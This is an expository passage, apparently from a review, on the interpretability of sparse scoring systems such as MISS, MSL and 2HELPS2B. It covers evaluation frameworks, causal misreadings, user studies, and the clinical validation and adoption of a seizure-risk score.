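In *Towards a Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2017), Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim classify evaluations by who takes part and what they do. In application-grounded evaluation, real users do the real task, such as doctors diagnosing patients. In human-grounded evaluation, people do a simplified task. Functionally grounded evaluation involves no people and uses a formal measure, such as the number of rows. The case for MISS relies on functionally grounded evaluation.

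The first of the two five-row MISS tables for heart disease illustrates these claims. A made-up patient has every listed feature except a reversible defect on the heart scan.

| Feature | Present | None | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No chest pain | yes | −4 | −2 | −1 |
| Normal resting ECG | yes | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Reversible defect | no | | | |
| No major vessel coloured on X-ray | yes | 2 | 0 | −1 |
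| Small ECG change after exercise | yes | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Bias | | −14 | −13 | −13 |
| Total | | −12 | −13 | −15 |

The claim that the table is interpretable could mean any of the following:

| Claim | Possible test | Answer for this patient |
|---|---|---|
| People can compute the prediction | Ask them to classify a new patient | no disease |
| People can say what would change it | Ask which single finding would change the class | a reversible defect or a coloured vessel, either of which changes it to moderate disease |
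| People notice when it is wrong | Include patients whom the table misclassifies | depends on what else the reader knows |
| People decide better with it | Compare decisions made with the table, with a black box and without help | depends on the outcome of treatment |

Each of these claims is harder to satisfy than the one before. The prediction takes one calculation, but answering the what-if question fully means trying five changes and comparing three totals each time. An abnormal resting ECG, for instance, would produce a tie between no disease and moderate disease, as would a larger ECG change. A person who can do all these sums may still not notice that the table omits something important.

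### Counting the work for one patient

Grzeszczyk and colleagues print three one-versus-rest scorecards for the same heart disease task. To use them, a doctor needs more facts about the patient, who is 60 and has a normal heart scan, a flat slope on the exercise ECG and no chest pain during exercise. The table below compares the effort of using the scorecards with that of using a made-up decision tree with three yes-or-no questions in a row.

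| | Points table | Three scorecards | Three-question tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different measurements needed | 5 | 8 | up to 3 |
| Different conditions checked | 5 | 11 | 3 |
| Points and biases read | 15 | 12 | 0 |
| Additions | 12 | 9 | 0 |
| Comparisons between totals | 2 | 2 | 0 |

The points table requires fewer measurements and checks than the scorecards, but not less arithmetic. Four of its rows apply to the patient, and each has three numbers to add, for a total of 12. Nine of the 15 scorecard rows apply, with one number each. In general, a table with *K* classes needs as many additions as *K* scorecards, each as long as the table, if the same share of rows applies. Rewriting the points table so that "none" always gets zero would reduce its additions from 12 to 8 without changing the prediction.

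Saving measurements probably matters more than saving arithmetic, because a heart scan takes much longer than adding two numbers. A user who wants probabilities has extra work with the points table or the scorecards, while a tree can show the share of each class at the end of each path.

A decision tree takes the least work to use for a single patient, but the whole tree can be much larger than a points table. Any points table with five binary features can be rewritten as a tree that needs at most five questions per patient and no addition. That tree has up to 31 questions and 32 endings, whereas the points table for three classes has five conditions and 18 numbers. Lipton makes this distinction between the size of a model and the number of steps needed for one prediction. An auditor who has to check the whole model may prefer the table, even though a nurse with one patient may prefer the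 tree.

A short tree may also be less accurate. The MISS benchmark doesn't settle this, because Grzeszczyk and colleagues didn't limit the depth of their trees. The trees that MISS outperformed may have been far too large for anyone to follow.

### A short table is not necessarily an understood one

Critics can object that sparsity is only a proxy for understanding. It is easy to count and to include in an integer program, but minimising the number of rows does not measure what readers learn from them. Very short models can even seem less credible to experts, who expect a complicated problem to have more than five relevant factors.

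Rudin and colleagues largely agree. They treat sparsity as one part of interpretability, and acknowledge that very sparse models almost always lose some accuracy. They defend short models on practical grounds, arguing that they are easier to memorise, question and check for typing errors. They cite the psychologist George Miller's estimate that people can handle seven items at once, give or take two.

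A multiclass table can easily exceed Miller's limit. A table with five rows and four columns holds 20 points, and the biases bring the total to 24 numbers. Because the limit concerns what people can keep in mind, it matters less for adding up numbers on a printed page than for understanding how the model works as a whole. That is difficult because, as Zhang and colleagues explain, the prediction for each class depends on the numbers for every class.

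A reader rarely needs all 20 points. The five-row MISS table for customer segments has two rows for different professions and two for different age ranges, so at most three rows, or 12 points, can apply to one customer. Someone who wants to know only why a customer belongs to segment A and not B can ignore two of the four columns. Fixing one column at zero would also reduce the 20 points to 15. But a doctor would still find a table like this much harder to memorise than a single column of points such as CHADS2, which many doctors have memorised.

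### Reading points as causes

In the heart disease table, having no chest pain multiplies the odds of severe disease, relative to no disease, by about 20. Doctors probably sent people without pain for tests only if they had other warning signs, so the figure doesn't show that chest pain protects the heart.

Grzeszczyk and colleagues warn against such causal readings. A feature can get positive points for one class merely because it is rare in another. Lipton gives the example of a two-class model that predicted a lower risk of death for pneumonia patients with asthma. These patients did better because hospitals treated them more aggressively. A hospital that used the model to decide who needed urgent care might withhold the treatment that had kept these patients alive.

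Sparsity can make this problem worse. Lipton points out that vaccination may appear to raise or lower the risk of flu, depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity. A five-row table leaves out many such features, so the points in the remaining rows partly reflect their effects.

Defenders of scoring systems usually reply that black boxes learn the same misleading associations, but readers can't see them. A doctor who saw points for asthma on a scorecard could question them and have the row removed. This is a real advantage, but only if the reader recognises that the row is implausible. Plausible rows can be just as misleading, and a clear layout may make them more persuasive.

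The confusion is especially likely with what-if questions. Rudin and colleagues recommend small whole numbers partly because they make such questions easy to answer. In their two-class sleep apnoea scorecard, a woman of 50 with a body mass index of 42 scores −2. If she developed hypertension, her score would rise to 2 and she would need a diagnostic test. Lowering her body mass index to just under 40 would then reduce the score to 0. These changes in score are correct, but other research is needed to establish whether losing the weight would reduce her risk of sleep apnoea.

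People can manipulate a published score because of the same gap between score and outcome. Lipton's example is the American credit scoring company FICO, which builds its two-class models with logistic regression on numbers cut into ranges. Borrowers can improve their debt ratio by asking for higher credit limits without becoming any more likely to repay. Rudin replies that if people can game a score, its designers probably chose poor features, and that a good score would reward real improvement. But such a score would need features that affect the outcome, and learning a scoring system from associations does not guarantee that its features do.

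### Different data, different tables

Grzeszczyk and colleagues acknowledge that each of the five training splits in their cross-validation produces a different table. Some of the differences are superficial, because tables with different numbers can make identical predictions. Others affect patients. The second five-row heart disease table replaces the normal resting ECG with an upward slope on the exercise ECG, which the patient above does not have:

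| | None | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| First table | 71% | 26% | 4% |
| Second table | 42% | 42% | 16% |

The first table predicts no disease, partly because the resting ECG is normal. The second does not use that finding and gives a tie. Each table shows exactly how its result was calculated, but neither calculation can be taken as the reason this patient is probably healthy or ill.

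More flexible interpretable models have the same problem. In *Navigating the Rashomon Effect*, Rosenberger, Schröppel and colleagues (2025) trained 92 versions of an additive model that predicts a number, the demand for rental bikes. The versions had comparable accuracy, but some left out the day of the week or the wind speed, and others forced the effect of temperature to run in only one direction. Managers who saw different versions might form different ideas of what drives demand.

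Rudin considers it an advantage when many models are equally accurate, because experts can choose the one that makes most sense to them or add requirements without losing accuracy. Methods that force the result to be stable take away some of that choice. She notes that other researchers in the field disagree.

Her reply works for a hospital choosing a model, since it needs only one good table. It is less satisfying for a patient or loan applicant, whose result may depend on which table the experts liked. A developer could train tables on many resamples of the data and report how often each feature appears and how often the predictions disagree. This would show which reasons are robust, though it would require more information than the scoring table itself provides.

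### Rows with opaque features

Even a short scoring table explains little if the reader does not know what its variables mean. The nine-row MISS table for customers includes the row "Var_1 = Cat_4", which stands for the fourth category of an anonymous variable. This row gives 2 points to segments A and D, 1 to B and 0 to C. A user can add these points correctly without knowing which characteristic of the customer they are based on.

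The objection also applies, in a milder form, to the pulmonary hypertension tables. Their rows use measurements from heart scans, such as the volume of the right ventricle and the angle of the wall between the ventricles, which a heart specialist can interpret but most patients cannot. Lipton adds that linear models often need heavily processed features to perform about as well as neural networks, which can work with nearly raw data. A model with simple weights may therefore need inputs that are hard to understand.

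Developers can respond by excluding features that their intended readers do not understand, though this may reduce accuracy. Rudin's argument depends on this step, because her claim about accuracy concerns data with naturally meaningful features. A table is therefore interpretable to particular readers, and its developer should say who they are.

### Putting accuracy and validation first

Lipton made a case for accuracy before Rudin's paper appeared. If trusting a model only means expecting it to perform well, good test results are enough and interpretability adds nothing. He warns that winning doctors' trust with transparent models could conflict with the longer-term goal of better health care, and that the demand for transparency may partly reflect institutional resistance to new methods. Post-hoc explanations let a developer keep the most accurate model, and people justify their own decisions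 in much the same way, although nobody can inspect what happens in their brains. But Lipton also cautions that developers may optimise post-hoc explanations to sound plausible even when they mislead.

Rudin and colleagues reply that test results can be misleading too. They cite a model for fertility treatment whose reported AUC was too high because the test included many obvious cases. A model can also test well by relying on something that will not carry over to new places. Rudin describes a neural network for reading chest X-rays that used the word "portable" in the images, which identified the type of machine.

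Better validation would partly solve both problems, and scoring systems need it as much as black boxes do. AUC can be as inflated for a scorecard, and AutoScore-Ordinal's points for time in the emergency department may not suit another hospital. The X-ray case also weakens Rudin's objection to post-hoc explanations. She writes that an interpretable model would have revealed the problem, but adds that even a black box with an explanation would have done so. An explanation can evidently help find a fault without being faithful in every detail.

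The two sides disagree less about trust than their conclusions suggest. Rudin and colleagues say that interpretable models let users decide whether to trust them, and that users may decide not to. They do not claim that such models create trust.

Rudin proposes that regulators forbid black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions whenever an interpretable model performs equally well. Her milder proposal would only require organisations that introduce a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. For the customer data in the MISS benchmark, the report would show that the five-row table has an AUC 0.05 lower than the best black boxes. Someone would still have to decide whether having a table that fits on a card justifies the lower AUC.

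## Experiments with people who read or use the models

A reader who understands a scoring system should be able to work out its prediction, say what would change it, notice when it is wrong and use it to make better decisions. Three studies of scoring systems each asked between 7 and 31 people to take part, and only one study used more than two classes. Thousands of people took part in experiments on other simple models, mostly linear ones, which add up weighted features as a scorecard does.

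### Advisers who built their own scoring list

Heid, Kornowicz and colleagues (2024), in *Human-AI Co-Construction of Interpretable Predictive Models*, asked seven university staff who advise students to estimate the chance that each of ten students would complete their course. The students came from a long-running German survey in which 65% succeeded. Each adviser then used an interactive tool to build a probabilistic scoring list (PSL, the two-class predecessor of MSL) with at most five features. The tool showed how well the current list predicted and could add the next feature automatically. The advisers then estimated students' chances again with the help of their own lists.

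| Adviser | Brier score before | Brier score with list | Average seconds before | Average seconds with list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.29 | 0.28 | 110.8 | 70.8 |
| 2 | 0.32 | 0.23 | 62.6 | 58.6 |
| 3 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 75.4 | 94.1 |
| 4 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 54.3 | 75.4 |
| 5 | 0.33 | 0.26 | 45.2 | 31.6 |
| 6 | 0.14 | 0.20 | 42.1 | 36.9 |
| 7 | 0.26 | 0.25 | 19.2 | 104.9 |
| Mean | 0.27 | 0.24 | 58.5 | 67.5 |

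Lower Brier scores are better, so the advisers improved slightly on average. They also did a little better than lists learned from the data alone, which averaged 0.26. But giving every student a 65% chance would have produced a score of about 0.23 (0.65 × 0.35). Neither the advisers nor the lists beat that on average, so the task was a poor test of what a good scoring list can do. With only ten students per round, the best and worst first-round scores would probably have moved towards the middle anyway.

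The advisers' average time rose by nine seconds with the lists, and Heid and colleagues conclude that the lists made them slower. But adviser 7 accounts for the whole increase. The average for the other six fell from 65 to 61 seconds, and four of the seven advisers were faster with their list.

The study had no comparison group, so practice could explain part of any change. The advisers had also just spent several minutes watching which features predicted success, so they might have done better afterwards even without the list. None of them used a black-box model, so the results can't show whether seeing the points mattered.

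The advisers thought aloud as they worked, and their remarks are more informative than the scores. Some of the cut-offs seemed unnatural to them. They did not know what to do with the feature "Male" when the student was a woman, although the correct step is to add no points. The direction of "Final school grade" also confused them, perhaps because lower grades are better in German schools. These are problems with binary features and their labels, and a multiclass table would have them too. "Female" and "Male" carry the same information, but a reader who sees only one has to remember that a "no" is also informative.

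One adviser was shown a 0% chance that a student would finish, objected that somebody always manages to, and said the real figure was more like 60%. PSL takes its probabilities from the training data, so a total that only a few students reached gets 0% if all of them dropped out. A developer could avoid this by adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the counts for each total. If none of four students succeeded, the prediction would then be 1 in 6, or 17%, which the adviser might have taken more seriously.

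The advisers usually treated the list as advice. When it gave one student 86%, an adviser who would normally have stayed closer to the average went up to 75%. The advisers often worked through all the features, although a scoring list lets the user stop early. Stopping early would have saved them little, because the screen already showed every feature of the student.

Before building their own lists, the advisers rated neuroticism as the strongest sign that a student would drop out. The lists learned from data relied more on poor school grades, distance learning and starting at an older age. Five of the seven advisers moved towards the data-driven list as they built their own, and four of them made large jumps when they used the automatic button. One adviser kept part-time study in the list because a performance chart showed that it improved the predictions, but regretted this after using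 the list and noticing that none of the students seemed to be studying part-time. The readable list let this adviser question a row, but only after accepting it because of the chart.

### Football positions without any help

In the only study connected with a multiclass points table, participants never saw the table. For the MSL paper, Heid and colleagues paid 31 people recruited online to sort footballers into four positions from their career statistics. Each person saw ten players, all with more than 50 matches, because players with fewer had proved too hard to classify in a trial run. Participants classified 63% of the players correctly on average, while an MSL table with 12 features classified 83% of the same test players correctly.

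That gap shows that the task is hard enough for help to be useful and easy enough for ordinary people to attempt, but not whether they could read the table or would trust it. People who said they knew more about football did slightly better, but with so few participants the correlation of 0.25 could easily be due to chance. Many participants were better than the model at recognising forwards, but only because the program had broken ties at random.

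Heid and colleagues describe this as groundwork for later experiments and leave testing whether people understand MSL to future work. They chose football because people recruited online are familiar with it, but not with wine chemistry or iris petals.

### What clinicians say they prefer

Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues showed four pairs of two-class scores to 18 clinicians from six countries. One score in each pair came from AgentScore, which gives every rule one point, and the other from FasterRisk. The scores were labelled "Model A" and "Model B", and the clinicians had to assume that both predicted equally well.

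| Question | Chose AgentScore | Chose FasterRisk |
|---|---|---|
| Which better matches the reasoning in clinical guidelines? | 85% | 15% |
| Which would be easier to apply at the bedside under time pressure? | 71% | 29% |
| Which would you prefer to deploy? | 81% | 19% |

Of the 18 clinicians, 12 preferred AgentScore overall, one preferred FasterRisk and five chose neither. The percentages in the table come from 72 judgements per question, four from each clinician. On guideline reasoning, 61% of the clinicians gave the same answer for all four pairs. The published significance tests treat the judgements as independent and so overstate the certainty. The preference for AgentScore still looks real, since 12 of the 13 clinicians who preferred one system chose it.

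The reason for the clinicians' preference is less clear. In their comments, they complained that points such as +3 and +5 need mental arithmetic, and they liked AgentScore's ratios, such as heart rate divided by blood pressure. Because the scores differed in both respects, the study cannot separate a liking for single points from a liking for familiar medical rules. The clinicians also apparently saw different FasterRisk scores from those in the accuracy benchmark, where Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues allowed FasterRisk only points of −1, 0 and +1.

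Nobody in the study calculated a score for a patient. Clinicians may be right that single points are easier to add, but the study did not count mistakes or measure time. The same clinicians said they would be fairly willing to use a score that needs mental arithmetic, rating it 3.9 on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 4.3 for a checklist with one point per item.

Their answers about trust changed much more, from an average of 2.7 for a clinical score generated by AI to 4.4 if somebody had validated it on 50,000 patients elsewhere. That fits Lipton's argument that good test results can earn trust without appeal to interpretability, though the clinicians only said what they would trust.

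If clinicians dislike points of 3 and 5 in one column, they would presumably dislike them more in the several columns of a MISS table, but nobody asked clinicians about such a table in any of the three studies.

### Does it help to see the calculation?

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues ran four experiments with 3,800 people recruited online. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear model. In the main design, some people were given a model with two features (bathrooms and floor area) and others were given one with eight. Within each group, some could see the model's weights and the rest saw only its prediction.

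Everyone saw the same apartments, with all eight facts about each one. The researchers chose the apartments so that the two models' rounded predictions agreed, except for one unusual apartment near the end. Differences in behaviour should therefore come from how the model was presented, not from how good its predictions were. The hidden model was still linear, so the experiments compare a visible calculation with a concealed one, not a simple model with a more accurate neural network.

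#### Predicting what the model will say

Unsurprisingly, people who saw the two-feature model with its weights were the best at guessing its predictions. The model adds $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot, so a person who knows the prediction for one apartment can adjust it for the next.

When the model had eight features, however, people who saw all the weights made larger errors in guessing the model's prediction than the other groups did, including those who saw no weights. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had not planned the analysis that showed this, but the result appeared in both of the first two experiments.

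The result is stronger evidence for making models short than for making them transparent. It does not carry over exactly to a points table, because adding 2 and 3 is easier than multiplying 726 square feet by a price. But a three-class table with five rows has 18 numbers, including the biases, while the eight-feature price model has nine (eight weights and a starting price).

A trial run for one of the experiments showed a further benefit of the small visible model. People who had been using it gave estimates for a new apartment that were closer to the model's prediction, even before they saw that prediction. They had apparently learned how much the model adds for a bathroom and started using that amount themselves. A doctor who knows CHADS2 by heart may do something similar, and will then learn the score's mistakes along with what it gets right.

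#### Following good advice

On ordinary apartments, people would have done better to accept the model's price than to adjust it. But people given the small, visible model followed its predictions no more closely than people given the large, hidden one. In the first experiment, they reported slightly more confidence in the model, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. In the second, the difference in reported confidence was too small to distinguish from chance.

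Distance from the prediction is an imperfect measure, since somebody may agree with a model without having listened to it. Another experiment therefore asked for an estimate before people saw the model and one afterwards, and calculated

$$\text{weight of advice}=\frac{|u_2-u_1|}{|m-u_1|},$$

where $u_1$ and $u_2$ are the person's first and final estimates and *m* is the model's prediction. Somebody who starts at $800,000, sees a prediction of $1.2 million and settles on $1 million has a weight of 0.5. This measure did not differ detectably between the small, visible model and the large, hidden one either. Nor did it matter whether the hidden source carried the label "Model" or "Human Expert".

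The researchers planned the first experiment to have an 80% chance of detecting a $50,000 difference in how far people strayed from the model, so a smaller benefit could have gone undetected. Still, people who had any of the models were more accurate on ordinary apartments than people who had none, so a simple visible model was at least as useful there as the hidden versions.

#### Noticing when the model is wrong

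The result that counts most against interpretable models involves an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model's predicted price is $700,000 higher than for the same apartment with one bathroom, because the model doesn't account for how unusual the combination is. People without a model gave lower prices. Among people with a model, those who could see its weights corrected the prediction less than those who couldn't.

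| Version of the experiment | Participants | Effect of visible weights on correcting the price |
|---|---|---|
| New York prices | 1,250 | corrected less |
| Prices scaled down to typical US levels | 750 | corrected less |
| Own estimate before seeing the model | 1,000 | no detectable difference |
| Two-feature model, no warning | 397 | corrected less |
| Two-feature model, with a warning that the apartment was unusual | 403 | no detectable difference |

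The first two rows include people who had no model. In those two experiments, people who saw the weights also did worse on a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms, whose selling price the researchers knew.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that the extra numbers distracted people from the apartment itself. Another possibility was that asking people to guess the model's prediction had fixed a high price in their minds, since those who saw the weights guessed it more accurately. The last experiment left out the guess, and people who saw the weights still did worse when there was no warning, so the guess cannot be the whole explanation. With a warning, people corrected the price more, and the difference more or less disappeared.

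The two-feature model ignores bedrooms, so its display may also have drawn participants' attention to bathrooms and floor area and away from the fact that made the apartment strange. A scorecard could have the same effect. A nurse who works through a card with five rows may look less carefully at a sixth finding that isn't on it.

The participants in these experiments got their predictions from a computer, whereas a nurse who adds the points by hand has to check each listed finding. Whether this checking makes people more alert or just busier is an open question. Having people make their own estimate first and flagging unusual cases removed the penalty in these experiments, and both precautions are easy to take.

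### Other measures of understanding

In *Explain, Edit, and Understand*, Arora, Pruthi and colleagues (2021) tested how well people understood a model by asking them to change its predictions as well as guess them. Participants read hotel reviews that a model had classified as genuine or fake, guessed the model's answer, and then edited the review to lower the model's confidence without changing the review's description of the stay. One model was a logistic regression on the words in the review, which is linear like a scorecard but has far more features.

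During training, some people saw highlights based on the weights of the words. The highlights then disappeared for the test.

| With the logistic regression, on test reviews | No highlights in training | Highlights in training |
|---|---|---|
| Correct guesses of the model's answer | 53.1% | 54.5% |
| Average reduction in the model's confidence | 5.9 points | 8.9 points |
| Reviews whose classification people reversed | 15.0% | 16.0% |

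Both groups' guesses stayed close to chance, but people who had seen the highlights were better at lowering the model's confidence. They had learned that certain words mattered, though not how all the words combined. People reversed 37% of the classifications while the highlights were on the screen, compared with 8% without them, but that advantage almost disappeared once the highlights were removed.

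People who use a points table may do better if they can keep it in front of them, since a model that has to be remembered must be much shorter than one that can be read from a card. The editing task also shows that a person can know what would change a prediction without being able to calculate the prediction, even though calculating it sounds easier.

The same experiment included BERT, a neural network for text. Popular methods for explaining its individual predictions did not help people lower its confidence, but the word weights of a linear model trained to imitate it did. Rudin objects to such imitations because they are wrong in places, but people still learned something from this one that they could use to lower BERT's confidence. This result supports post-hoc explanations, though it is not a reason to trust one in a particular case.

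Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues (2022) compared interpretable models with black boxes for public policy in *It's Just Not That Simple*. They did not observe a direct trade-off between accuracy and explainability, and they did not find the interpretable models more explainable. Only the first finding agrees with Rudin. They suggest that interpretable models may be less explainable than people assume, and that more information about a model can confuse its users, as the price experiments also suggest. Neither study used scoring systems, so a short table of whole numbers might still do better than the simple models tested.

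### Who chose the features, and who is using the model

Scoring systems are short enough for experts to choose the features, and developers often hope that this will make users more willing to accept the result. Kornowicz and Thommes (2024) tested this idea on 216 people in Britain in *Algorithm, Expert, or Both?*. Participants diagnosed heart disease and predicted the results of football matches. They gave an answer, saw a model's advice and could then change their answer. They received a bonus of 20 pence for each correct decision.

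About half of the participants could choose whether experts, an algorithm or both had selected the model's features. They asked for both most often, then experts alone, and an algorithm alone least often. The other participants got one of the three methods at random and relied on the advice about equally with each. Letting people choose the method made no detectable difference to their reliance either. Participants followed the advice more often in medicine than in football.

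The experiment divided 107 people among three methods, so it may have been too small to detect a modest effect. Participants also only chose who would select the features. The advisers in the student study were much more involved, because they picked features and points for their own lists. The experiment therefore gives reason to doubt that putting an expert's name on a scorecard will change people's behaviour, but it does not test whether building a scorecard does.

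Kornowicz and Thommes also did not examine whether people were right to follow the advice. Relying more on a model helps only when the model is better than the person, and a doctor who follows every scorecard is no longer checking them for mistakes.

Nearly all of the large experiments recruited members of the public online. *A comparative user study of human predictions in algorithm-supported recidivism risk assessment* (Portela, Castillo and colleagues, 2024) also included students and professionals, some of whom worked with RisCanvi, the tool the Catalan justice system uses to assess prisoners. Participants predicted whether a released prisoner would return to prison within two years, then saw the risk estimated by a machine-learning version of the tool and could revise their answer. The advice made predictions more accurate in all groups, and the students and professionals outperformed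 the online workers.

This experiment tested how people take advice, not how they read a model, but it suggests caution about applying results from online workers to specialists, who may also notice different errors. In group discussions, professionals said they would not want a fully automatic system but would use a system for training, consistency and double-checking difficult cases.

Portela and colleagues also review earlier work on how to present risk. In one study, people predicted more accurately from numbers than from labels such as "high risk". In another, people judged the risk of violence to be higher when they saw it as a frequency instead of a percentage. The way a scorecard's lookup table presents risk may therefore affect decisions even when the points stay the same.

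### Language models as readers

Experiments with people are slow, so some researchers now use language models to read the printed form of a model and answer questions about it. Singh, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTIC-IMODELS*, wrote 200 such tests. For example, the language model might read

$$y = 2.98x_0 + 1.97x_1 + 0.03x_2 + 0.01$$

and have to predict *y* when $x_0$ is 2 and the other two are 0. The answer is 5.97. Other tests ask which feature matters most, how the prediction changes with an input, or which input would produce a given prediction. In one illustration with a linear model, the language model passed three tests but could not work backwards from a prediction to an input.

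On 157 held-out tests, the language model GPT-4o answered 69% of questions correctly for ordinary linear regression, 66% for a small decision tree and 17% for TabPFN. The score reflects the printout as much as the model, and TabPFN's low score is unsurprising because no short printout can contain the calculation of a large neural network.

Singh and colleagues had coding agents design models that predict well and pass the tests. One of the best, HingeEBM, scored 0.71 on the tests and predicted almost as well as TabPFN. It prints a simplified linear equation but predicts with a more precise calculation that it does not print. By Rudin's standards, that makes it a black box with an explanation attached, even though a reader can answer most questions about it. Some of the other models scored well on the development tests because their printouts contained the answers, and they scored much worse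 on the held-out tests.

The tests cover only models that predict a number, not integer scoring systems or models that predict a class. Singh and colleagues say it is unclear how well the test scores reflect what people would understand. A language model's ability to add up a points table is weak evidence that a nurse would do so correctly, because a nurse may be tired at the end of a shift or skip a row when a patient is waiting.

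Developers could still use language models to find faults in a table before paying for a human study. For example, they could ask several models which class the "no chest pain" row of the MISS heart disease table favors, once with the printed numbers (−4, −2 and −1) and once with the equivalent 0, 2 and 3. If the models misread the printed version, people might too, and a human study could then focus on that row.

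### Which claims the experiments test

None of these studies compares users who are given a multiclass points table with users who are given a black box. The football task would suit such a comparison, since people understand it but get more than a third of the answers wrong without help. One group could see the MSL table and its prediction, a second group only that prediction, and a third group the prediction of a more accurate black box. Comparing the first two groups would show how much seeing the table helps, and comparing the first with the third would show whether extra accuracy helps more.

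| Study | Claim it tests | Model | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heid and colleagues (student advisers) | People decide better with a list they helped to build | Two-class scoring list with up to five features | 7 advisers |
| Heid and colleagues (MSL) | None about interpretability; measures unaided accuracy | Four-class points table that participants never saw | 31 people online |
| Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues | Clinicians prefer checklists with one point per rule | Pairs of two-class scores | 18 clinicians |
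| Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues | People can predict a visible model, follow it when it is right and correct it when it is wrong | Linear price model with two or eight features | 3,800 people online |
| Arora and colleagues | People can predict a model's answer and change it | Two-class logistic regression and BERT | Online workers |
| Bell and colleagues | Interpretable models are easier to explain than black boxes | Interpretable and black-box models for public policy | People working with the models |
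| Kornowicz and Thommes | People rely more on a model if experts chose its features | Two-class advice on heart disease and football | 216 people online |
| Portela and colleagues | People predict better with advice from a risk tool | Machine-learning version of RisCanvi | Online workers, students and professionals |
| Singh and colleagues | Language models can answer questions from a printout | Models that predict a number | No people |

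## What happens when scoring systems are used in practice

No learned scoring system for unordered classes appears to be in routine use. The papers on FAIRScoringSystems, MISS and MSL report benchmarks and worked examples. The evidence from practice comes from two-class scores learned from data and from older medical scores that people built without an optimiser.

### A seizure score built with RiskSLIM

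2HELPS2B estimates the risk that a hospital patient will have a seizure during continuous electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity. In very ill patients, seizures often cause no visible movement, so doctors can detect them only by keeping the electrodes on and reading hours of recordings. Ustun, Rudin and a group of neurologists built the score with RiskSLIM from the same 5,427 recordings as the four-feature seizure scorecard described earlier. It has six binary features:

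| Part of the name | Feature | Points |
|---|---|---|
| 2H | A repeating pattern faster than 2 hertz (with one exception) | 1 |
| E | Isolated epileptiform discharges (spikes or sharp waves) | 1 |
| L | Repeating patterns on one side of the brain, or independently on both | 1 |
| P | "Plus" features: extra fast, sharp or rhythmic activity on top of such a pattern | 1 |
| S | An earlier seizure, known or suspected | 1 |
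| 2B | Brief bursts of rhythmic activity that may be small seizures | 2 |

Rudin and Ustun point out that a doctor who remembers the model's name can reconstruct the whole model. Suppose a patient with a brain haemorrhage had a twitching arm before the recording, and the EEG shows slow periodic discharges on one side. The patient's total score is 2, which corresponds to a predicted risk of 27%.

*Assessment of the Validity of the 2HELPS2B Score* (Struck, Tabaeizadeh Fesharaki and colleagues, 2020) tested the score on 2,111 new patients from six hospitals in the United States and Belgium. Of these patients, 22% had a seizure.

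| Total | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted risk | under 5% | 12% | 27% | 50% | 73% | 88% |
| Observed, original recordings | 3% | 12% | 34% | 52% | 71% | 84% |
| Observed, new patients | 4% | 15% | 34% | 55% | 75% | 93% |

The calibration error was 4.0%, which met the target of less than 5% that they had set, but its confidence interval runs up to 6.2%. The error on the original recordings was 2.7%. The AUC was 0.804, slightly below the original 0.819. The test was not fully independent, because some of the score's developers took part in it and nearly half of the patients came from Massachusetts General Hospital, which had helped to develop the score. It also covered only patients whom doctors had already chosen to monitor for at least 12 hours.

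Struck and colleagues then calculated the score from the first hour of EEG alone, leaving out patients who had a seizure in that hour. The calibration error hardly changed, at 4.2%. From the times of later seizures, they worked out how long to monitor each group so that the chance of missing a seizure in the next 72 hours stays below 5%:

| Total after one hour | Seizure risk | Recommended monitoring | Chance of missing a seizure |
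|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.1% | 1 hour | 3.1% |
| 1 | 12.0% | 12 hours | 4.0% |
| 2 or more | 26.6% | at least 24 hours | 3.1% |

A hospital that accepted only a 2% chance would need 3.3, 29 and 30.3 hours. The medium-risk group would then get 29 hours instead of 12, so the saving depends heavily on how much risk the staff accept.

The score also separated patients by seizure risk in Taiwan, where the recordings were much shorter. In *Predicting Seizure Risk from Routine Electroencephalographs in Medical Intensive Care Units*, Hsiao, Chang and colleagues (2025) applied it to 670 EEGs, most of which lasted 20 to 30 minutes. Seizures followed 12% of the recordings that scored 1 and all of those that scored 4 or more, but only five recordings scored that high.

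### What changed in hospitals that adopted it

The largest reported effect comes from a Duke University announcement, Kingery's *Simple Machine Learning Scorecard for Seizures is Saving Lives*. According to Kingery, monitoring time per patient fell by 63.6% after the University of Wisconsin and Massachusetts General Hospital had used the score for a year, which saved $6.1 million. Kingery adds that the hospitals could monitor nearly three times as many patients, but this follows from the first figure, since the time once spent on one patient would now cover 2.7. Kingery does not describe how the reduction was measured, mentions no comparison group, and gives no figures for deaths to support the title.

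A Texas study gives more detail and shows a much smaller effect. In January 2025, three campuses of the University of Texas Medical Branch began adding the total, the seizure risk and the recommended monitoring time to EEG reports. Valaparla, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Optimization of continuous EEG monitoring in the inpatient setting*, compared the next four months with the two months before, for patients with totals of 0 to 2 and no seizures.

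| Total | Hours before | Hours after | Recommended hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22.4 (14 patients) | 16.4 (16 patients) | 1 |
| 1 | 27.6 (22 patients) | 22.0 (47 patients) | 12 |
| 2 | 30.8 (9 patients) | 26.0 (38 patients) | 24 |

They report a reduction of 22.5%, short of their 30% goal. That figure matches the fall from December (28 hours), the higher of the two earlier months, to February (21.7 hours), the lowest of the later ones. Based on the averages in the table, the fall was only 15%, from 26.6 to 22.6 hours, and would have been 19% if the mix of totals had stayed the same.

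Staff also kept monitoring patients with a total of 0 for 16 hours on average, although the report they had recommended one hour. Valaparla and colleagues found that most of the low-risk patients with more than 24 hours of monitoring were in intensive care after a cardiac arrest. Doctors may have continued the EEG to judge these patients' chances of recovery, which 2HELPS2B does not estimate.

The comparison excluded anyone who had a seizure during EEG monitoring, so the later group necessarily had none. All 18 patients excluded for seizures had first-hour totals above 2, which is more reassuring. A search of the low-risk patients' records found no visible seizures after monitoring stopped, but seizures without visible signs would have been missed.

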